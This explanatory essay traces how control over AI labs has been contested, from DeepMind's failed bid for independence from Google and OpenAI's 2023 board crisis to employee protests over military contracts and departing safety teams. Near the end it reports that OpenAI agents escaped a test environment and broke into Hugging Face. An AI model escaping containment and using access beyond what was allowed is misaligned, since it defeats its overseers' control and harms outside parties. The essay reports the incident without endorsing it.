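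The two sides nevertheless reached a term sheet in 2016, which outlines a deal before lawyers write the binding contract. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected, and no contract followed. Google was then building AI into its products, and if DeepMind had become independent, Pichai would have had to bargain for research that Google already owned.

### The plan to leave

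The founders then considered raising $5 billion from other investors and leaving. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, offered $1 billion of it.

Hodson reports that DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £282 million (about $360 million) in 2017, after it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. At that rate, the $5 billion would have lasted almost fourteen years. But the research was getting more expensive, and an independent DeepMind could not have counted on selling services to Google or using its computers.

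Google's contracts made the plan even harder. Google owned the code and the trained systems, and employment terms bound each researcher to the company individually. Non-solicitation clauses, which bar departing employees from recruiting former colleagues, made it hard to bring the team along. An investor would have been putting billions into a few well-known people with no product, who might be sued if what they built was too close to the old one.

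The founders also had their own money at stake, because part of what they and the early employees had earned from the sale depended on their staying for a set period, an arrangement known as an earn-out. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million, and a source close to DeepMind told him that Alphabet had pushed back the founders' earn-outs by two years.

The threat had some force because a non-solicitation clause does not stop engineers from resigning of their own accord, and many at DeepMind felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to the parent company. Hodson thought this gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, which would rather employ these people at arm's length than see them go to Facebook or Apple. But a mass departure would have broken up the laboratory that Hassabis had spent his career preparing to run. Hodson judged him unlikely to leave, and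 Google's managers could presumably see that too.

### The 2018 terms and the end of the talks

The negotiations turned to a different legal form, the company limited by guarantee, which British charities often use. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can gain control by buying them. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails. Under terms discussed in 2018, DeepMind would have received $15 billion over ten years.

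That comes to $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's loss in 2017. At that rate, the $5 billion that the founders had hoped to raise would have lasted three years and four months, and Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted eight months. DeepMind could hardly have found a better offer elsewhere, so it had to ask Google for its independence.

The new form would also have reversed Hart's problem. Google would have paid for ten years of research while someone else held the residual control rights, and it would have borne the cost of anything its licence to use the results didn't cover.

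While these talks went on, Google took over a part of DeepMind that already had outside oversight. Suleyman had set up a health division whose software was meant to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened. Because the work used patients' records, he appointed an independent panel to review it. In 2016 he wrote that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018, five days after news of a new Google Health division, DeepMind announced that its health team would move there. Its partner hospitals had three days' notice. One panel member, Mike Bracken, had resigned in December 2017 because, according to several people, he thought the panel was mostly for show. Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert,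 argued that members' freedom to speak publicly made their oversight more radical than Bracken expected.

The hospitals had more control than the panel did. DeepMind told Hodson that the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals agreed. The contracts covered a specific, existing service, which is much easier to define in writing than a promise about AGI.

In December 2019 Page handed the running of Alphabet to Pichai, who had opposed the 2016 terms. Hodson had described Page as the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, and a sympathetic one. The delay also favoured Google, because it still owned everything while the two sides had no agreement.

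In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces part of the Wall Street Journal report that made this public. The Journal's sources said that the founders had sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they did not think a single corporation should control such powerful technology. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) summarises the same report and adds that the options included a partial spin-out and that Alphabet ended the negotiations. These details fit Mallaby's outline well, but the sums of money are harder to check.

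Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. After five years of bargaining, the founders had less control than under the 2014 agreement, which, as Hodson describes it, gave them seats on the board and control of AGI.

### The merger with Google Brain

Late in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's leaders feared that people would use it instead of their search engine. In April 2023 they combined DeepMind and Google Brain into one division, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. The stated aim was to "significantly accelerate" progress. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

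Google had a reasonable case for the merger, because two expensive groups in the same company had been competing for chips and staff while a much smaller rival overtook both. A laboratory that falls behind also has less say over how the most capable systems are used, regardless of its charter. The merger ended the separation that DeepMind's founders had tried to make permanent, but it gave Hassabis authority over many more people and over Google's main models.

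Mallaby reports that Hassabis now thinks influence from inside Google works better than the formal independence he once wanted. One argument for this view is that the nine-member board would have governed only DeepMind. Google Brain could still have built AGI on Google's orders, and Google would have had good reason to favour the team it could command. As head of the division that merged the two, Hassabis could influence all of its work. But he had lost the negotiation over independence, and having to come to terms with that gave him reason to prefer the arrangement he ended up with. His influence also depended on keeping his job, which was Pichai's decision.

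DeepMind's work moved closer to Google's products. In April 2024 Google brought its model-building teams together in DeepMind. Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind* reports that the team behind the Gemini chatbot joined later that year, which Pichai said would speed the deployment of new models in the app. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees, and some found the combination frustrating, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

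DeepMind's reasons for restricting publication changed with its priorities. Before the merger, researchers complained to Hodson that they needed several layers of approval to submit a paper, and DeepMind's reason then was that it did not want to scare the public about AGI. By April 2025 the motive was commercial, and the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was imposing a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic. This weakens researchers' bargaining power somewhat, since other employers learn what they can do from their published work.

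### The 2026 reorganisation

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would run the division as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he had chosen to hand over operations so that he could "influence what is to come to the best of my ability". His role with the people building Gemini was now to advise them.

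Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). One said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. DeepMind lost its separate chief executive during a dispute with staff over military contracts, and the engineers saw the change as a loss of independence. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

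Mallaby saw less of a break, saying that Hassabis had been acting as a statesman for AI for a while and that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the research, according to 赵 in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The month before, Hassabis had proposed an American-led body through which AI companies would regulate themselves, modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. This suggests he wanted influence over AGI outside Google as well as within it.

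Commercial pressure was probably another reason for the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and Nolan's engineers blamed the company for neglecting its models' coding ability. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, the head of an AI subscription company, as saying that Google needed to catch up on coding while Hassabis cared more about other research directions, such as models of how the world works. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this influenced Pichai. In an interview reported in Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said, "Being at the frontier is priority zero." By then, new Gemini models had restored much of Google's standing.

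Dean left on the day the reorganisation was announced and, with several colleagues, started Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation with Google as an investor and supplier of computing power. This gave him the kind of independence DeepMind's founders had wanted. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean told the New York Times they might make decisions that were not in the company's purest financial interests. Google could support Dean without giving up the Gemini models because he was starting something new, whereas Project Mario would have taken away a whole laboratory.

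Later that month Google decided to move about 90 responsibility staff out of DeepMind in early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that they were to join the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy, and that some employees feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. The Wall Street Journal first reported the move, based on an internal email, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* notes. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users' minds. Some members asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026),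 which summarises the Journal's article.

In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible-AI teams into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Two years later it argued for the opposite arrangement, saying that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to shape safety across its models and products.

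The distance matters because these staff have influence mainly through what they find out. If they learn about a new model late, they have less time to test it and less to tell the people who decide on its release. Helen King, who has led DeepMind's responsibility work, assured staff about their access, computing power, headcount and outside publication, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, relaying a Quartz report. Access is probably the most important of these. If the Gemini teams stop sharing what they are building, a manager's assurance lets the testers complain to someone but doesn't entitle them to see the model.

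## 2015–2023: OpenAI's nonprofit board and the failed dismissal of its chief executive

OpenAI's founders began with the independence that DeepMind's founders spent years bargaining for after selling their company. They launched their laboratory in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so no company could buy it and no investor could vote out its directors. Eight years later the board dismissed the chief executive. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

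### A charity that could refuse a release

In November 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk a plan for OpenAI's board. The two men and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on it and elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others in response to a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection probably favours the company.

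The founders wanted to prevent a single owner from controlling AGI. They were thinking of Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Their plan also let directors who answered to no investor decide whether to release a dangerous system.

It included little about money. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. OpenAI (2025) alleges in a court pleading that he pledged $1 billion in donations. By the company's own count, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else.

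### Musk's terms

By 2017 the researchers had concluded that donations would not pay for AGI. Sutskever told Musk in June that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He explained that a large cluster of chips used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to link hundreds of chips to run one experiment a hundred times larger, and the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10- to 100-fold. In July he asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and guessed that Google Brain had about 100,000. He saw reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI.

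In OpenAI's account, Musk agreed that summer that the next step was a for-profit company, and the argument moved to who would control it. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported on 4 September that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of the shares. He also wanted to be chief executive. About a week later he proposed a board on which his funding round would carry the right to appoint four directors, and Altman, Sutskever and their co-founder Greg Brockman would hold three seats.

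Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to perhaps sixteen members, where his four votes would give him 25%, the least he would be comfortable with. But under the terms in the same email, the board could add a member only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's appointees could have kept it at seven, where he had a majority, for as long as he liked. He thought this hardly mattered, because in his experience a good board's decisions almost never come down to one vote.

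Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose on 15 September. Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that Musk had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. They argued that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it should not adopt a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose. They told Altman that they could not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they expected their shares to pay off within two or three years.

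In the email, Sutskever and Brockman disagreed with an argument Musk had apparently made in the talks, that the researchers' greatest power was their ability to leave. They thought that once a company was really on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. The theory of hold-ups supports their view for a finished system, but it gives less guidance on how close a company must be to finishing one before its staff lose their power.

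Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the founders committed to staying. By the company's account, he then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, with a billion-dollar budget from the start. The team did not want to work there. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI gave a milder reason at the time, saying that Tesla's growing interest in AI had presented him with a conflict of interest (Fortune, 2019).

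Musk and Altman still disagree about what they promised each other. Altman testified in 2026 that the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk testified that he had given purely for a charitable purpose and that Altman had reassured him about the talk of a for-profit company, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* reports that the evidence included Brockman's journal, in which he called the nonprofit mission "a lie". The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure.

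### The capped-profit company

The founders had refused to let one man control AGI and had lost their largest donor, but they still needed money for computer chips. In March 2019 they created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money and give employees a stake. The nonprofit's board, which elected its own members, controlled the partnership.

OpenAI (2019) described several safeguards. The partnership's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of the mission, and every investor and employee signed a document agreeing that this duty came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time. Where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote. Three of the eight directors in March 2019 worked for the company: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

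The partnership also capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the first round. By TechCrunch's calculation, an investor who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. Any profit above an investor's cap would go to the nonprofit. Below the cap, investors had the same reasons to press for revenue as they would in any other company.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, in return for exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a licence to its technology short of AGI. GeekWire, a technology news site, went through more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had told colleagues the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and so neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". By January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment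 of $13 billion, about seven times the outlay, in a memo that GeekWire also describes. A footnote in the memo added an increase of 20% a year from 2025, which would double the sum in about four years.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, and only the board could choose the chief executive. But because Microsoft had supplied 85% of the investors' money, the 2019 agreement effectively gave it a veto over mergers, payouts, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure. That veto mattered again in the restructuring of 2025.

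In 2019, OpenAI said it could build the most value by developing new technology rather than commercial products. In 2022, the goal people cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes made at the time by Mira Murati, then a vice-president. She testified that Altman had told her the company needed to reach that goal to keep getting money from Microsoft.

The board knew less and less about what the company was doing. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman says that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he probably had not emailed them about the release. Even on his account, the board had the right to withhold consent but no chance to consider whether the release needed it.

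### From Friday to Tuesday

Sutskever wanted Altman gone for at least a year before he could act. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he was waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. After several directors left in 2023, six remained: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, who were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever and the outsiders made up the majority he had been waiting for, with four of the six seats.

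The outsiders asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, by then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check them with the others involved. In one section he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague thought of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever had never asked the colleague, and did not know whether the model at issue, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

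The four directors told Murati on the evening of Thursday 16 November that she would be interim chief executive. At noon the next day, California time, they dismissed Altman and published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati had told Microsoft about the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard of it. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. By Friday night Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers had resigned.

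On Saturday the directors looked for a way to keep the laboratory going without Altman. One idea was to merge with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever recalled that on a call with Anthropic's leaders he was very unhappy about the idea and the other directors were much more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. According to Lopatto's report from the trial, Toner testified that having Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, run OpenAI was worth considering among a set of difficult options. The plan had some basis in the Charter, which allowed a merger with an organisation that shared OpenAI's values, but it would probably have needed Microsoft's approval.

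That evening Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent Altman a message from Smith, whose lawyers had prepared papers to create a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and planned to file them on Monday morning. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella announced that night that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

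On Monday employees published a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down. More than 750 eventually signed, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The company had about 770 employees. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. In an interview that day, Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance and said that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

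Altman spent Tuesday texting Microsoft's executives about who should sit on the next board. When he asked whether particular candidates would be acceptable, Nadella rejected two. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* identifies them as Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that Altman's side had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. One person Nadella suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, later joined the board.

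That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a three-member board of D'Angelo, former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman did not get his seat back until 2024, and he had to accept an investigation into his conduct.

### What the investigation and the trial established

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever, asked in his deposition about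 the integrity of the investigation, said he had been too far removed from it to judge.

Later testimony supports most of this, including the criticism of the directors. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner herself said the directors did not hear from Altman or Brockman or consult any investors. Newsday reported that she told the court there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, only "a pattern of behavior".

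Whether Altman deceived the board remains in dispute. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Toner and McCauley testified that he withheld information and sometimes lied, and that Murati testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and swore that he had not tried to deceive the directors, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The answer affects how much weight to put on WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the cause of his dismissal. A part-time board relies on the chief executive to tell it what is dangerous, so if it had good reason to distrust him, it could not oversee safety either, even if they had not disagreed about any particular model.

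### Why the board gave way

Employees' loyalty to Altman explains how the revolt began. Pachocki and the others resigned two days before Microsoft made its public offer. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of staff had promised Altman and Brockman they would follow. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

The employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Nadella said in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at trial he acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion. The lower figure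 averages more than $30 million per employee, though senior people would have received far more. Self-interest and loyalty are hard to tell apart, because anyone who thought Altman made the company valuable had both reasons to sign. Sutskever, whose stake was later worth billions, testified that he had not worried about losing it but had feared for the company itself, according to Calcalist.

Neither motive would have forced the directors to give in if employees had faced a real loss by leaving. At DeepMind, the founders' plan to walk out had failed partly because of contracts, deferred pay and the need to raise billions from new investors. Microsoft removed most of these obstacles for OpenAI's staff in one weekend. It could supply the chips and compensate staff for their lost shares, and it already had a licence to the technology. California's courts also do not enforce non-compete clauses.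 Kahn anticipated this on the Sunday morning, writing in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) that Nadella held the trump cards despite having no seat on the board.

The offer also made the board's last resort, letting OpenAI collapse, useless. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, defeating its mission, Toner answered that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible for a board meant to prevent dangerous AGI, provided that the work stops. If the whole team moved to Microsoft, the work would continue inside an ordinary corporation, with no nonprofit above it. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us", according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. She was one of the directors who resisted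 longest, so her testimony is the strongest evidence that Microsoft's offer decided the outcome, whatever had started the revolt.

Nadella denies demanding Altman's return. He testified that he would have preferred not to hire the team, but that the worst outcome for Microsoft would have been losing them to a competitor. Both statements can be true. Microsoft depended so heavily on OpenAI that it needed to offer the staff jobs, and once it had done so, it did not have to demand that Altman return.

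The board's silence made its position worse. It gave employees only one sentence to explain the removal of their leader, and Nadella said that he never got a specific explanation either. A director with a documented case might have persuaded some of the researchers, or at least given them something to argue about. But the directors' case was second-hand and rested largely on Murati, who privately supported removing Altman while she was in touch with him about his possible return. Publishing it would have exposed her and raised questions that nobody had investigated. The directors were also under legal pressure. Robison reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam* (2023) that Toner accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her. The board probably lost any allies it might have had by staying silent, but it is hard to see what statement would have kept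 750 people from signing.

The 2019 rules worked as intended inside the boardroom. The three outsiders who voted to dismiss Altman had no shares to protect, and nobody could overrule their vote. But running the company required the consent of its staff, who did hold shares, and the continued cooperation of Microsoft, which hoped to earn tens of billions. The board kept its formal authority until it signed that authority away, but it had lost its real authority by Monday because it could no longer get anyone to carry out its decision.

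The staff petitioned and threatened to resign en masse, which is how researchers usually restrain an employer. Here they used those means against the board, the only body with the duty and the legal power to restrain the company, and they won completely. They could have done this and still cared about safety, since most had never seen the directors' evidence, and many may have believed that a broken OpenAI would leave AGI to a less careful competitor. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the new board had a background in safety. He replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that he had wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

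## 2018–2026: what employees' objections changed

The OpenAI staff who revolted in November 2023 wanted their company to carry on as before, and Microsoft was ready to hire them if it didn't. Employees more often ask a company to give up something its managers want, without a job offer like Microsoft's. They have won some of these disputes, but the company usually kept the power to reverse the concession.

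### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone video. About 4,000 employees signed an internal petition against it and twelve resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and its new AI Principles ruled out work on weapons and surveillance (Clubic, *Google face à une fronde interne sur l’usage militaire de son IA*, 2026).

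The petitioners kept Google out of the programme but did not stop it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the contract. Its Maven software now helps military staff identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, by removing the clause on weapons and surveillance. It didn't need anyone else's consent because it hadn't made the pledge to any particular party. Hassabis cited global competition for leadership in AI. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents built on its Gemini models for the Pentagon's three million staff to use on unclassified systems.

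Financial Express' *'We call on you, Sundar'* (2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. A third of them withheld their names for fear of retaliation. They argued mainly that on classified networks, which are cut off from the internet, Google cannot see what users ask Gemini or what they do with the answers. Google had reportedly proposed contract terms prohibiting domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control, but the signatories thought it could not enforce them because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.

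Google announced the deal before the end of the month. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", with restrictions on the two uses Google had raised. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto a use and to see little of what the military was doing.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had tried to change the terms from inside. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he says he wrote 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight mechanisms, and proposed that Jeff Dean head a review body. Dean did not take it up. Hassabis told Turner to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, who did not act on it until after Google had signed the contract. Dean and Hassabis had both pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner resigned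 in June. He later asked in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, what influence employees could claim by staying if they had not won a single binding provision on such a clear question.

That is one participant's account, and his belief that Dean could have stopped the deal is a guess. But the outcome supports his scepticism, since Google kept the agreement. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also resigned in June over the military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the deal. According to Financial Express's *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Google told the BBC that it had safe channels for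 raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

The petition drew roughly a sixth as many signatures as the one in 2018, and Google was by then competing with Amazon and Microsoft for military work. OpenAI had signed a similar agreement in February, hours after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing one. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Department of War named eight companies with classified-network agreements. Google's managers could expect that refusing would lose them customers and perhaps provoke the government, and that those networks would use AI anyway.

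### Timnit Gebru and the right to publish

Timnit Gebru's 2020 dispute with Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI team, began with a research paper. She had written it with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others about the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and readers' tendency to believe that the models understand language. Managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She asked who had reviewed it and what their objections were, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. Google refused and said it was accepting her resignation immediately.

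Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias, and that Gebru had submitted it a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Members of her team replied that the company often approved papers at a day's notice. Google also objected to an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minority staff.

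More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter. Pichai apologised for the doubts the episode had raised and promised a review. After the review, Google changed how it handled departures and approved research. On the day it announced the changes, it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared in March 2021, and the dispute brought it far more readers. But Google's managers still decide what its researchers may publish, as the later delays at DeepMind show.

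### OpenAI's safety teams and its exit terms

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to a new Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. The promise covered the compute OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. If the company later had ten times as many chips, 20% of the original stock would be 2% of the total. The promise also gave the team no way to claim its share from managers who wanted the chips for something else.

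Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports. OpenAI closed the team that week and moved its work into other research groups.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, estimated that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* quotes him as saying that those who left had not coordinated but were "individually giving up". Because they left one at a time, OpenAI never faced a collective threat to quit like the one that had defeated its board the previous November. Their departures also left fewer people inside to object, which is the danger Hirschman saw in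 exit. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic.

OpenAI's later safety teams did not last long either. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team but confirmed that specialists in different areas now reported separately to the head of safety.

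Former staff won one dispute quickly. Departing employees had to promise not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. After Vox reported this in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and released them from the promise unless it bound both sides, according to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*. OpenAI gave up very little, but the concession was hard to take back because the people it released could criticise the company at once.

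In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from DeepMind published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* lists their four demands: that companies stop using agreements that forbid criticism, provide an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, support open criticism that does not reveal trade secrets, and not punish anyone who goes public after official channels have failed.

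### The pacing letter and the dismissals of 2026

By 2026 many employees were objecting to the speed of the whole industry. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to pace AI development, launched with over 1,100 signatories and later had 1,386. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which one signatory, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 were 8–10% of all staff at the leading laboratories.

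Events that summer made the letter harder to dismiss. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reported on the incident at the end of August. Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei then called for a slower pace and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis broadly agreed. Coxon's resignation is very unlikely to have been the only cause, since it followed the letter, the hack and METR's report.

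The companies first offered outsiders access rather than a slowdown. Anthropic agreed to let METR's staff work inside the company almost as employees, but told its own staff not to share the internal designs of its models. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and removed some findings from what METR could publish. Altman later told staff that there were few workable proposals for a speed limit and that OpenAI could not risk falling behind its rivals, according to Inc. Russia, citing The Information.

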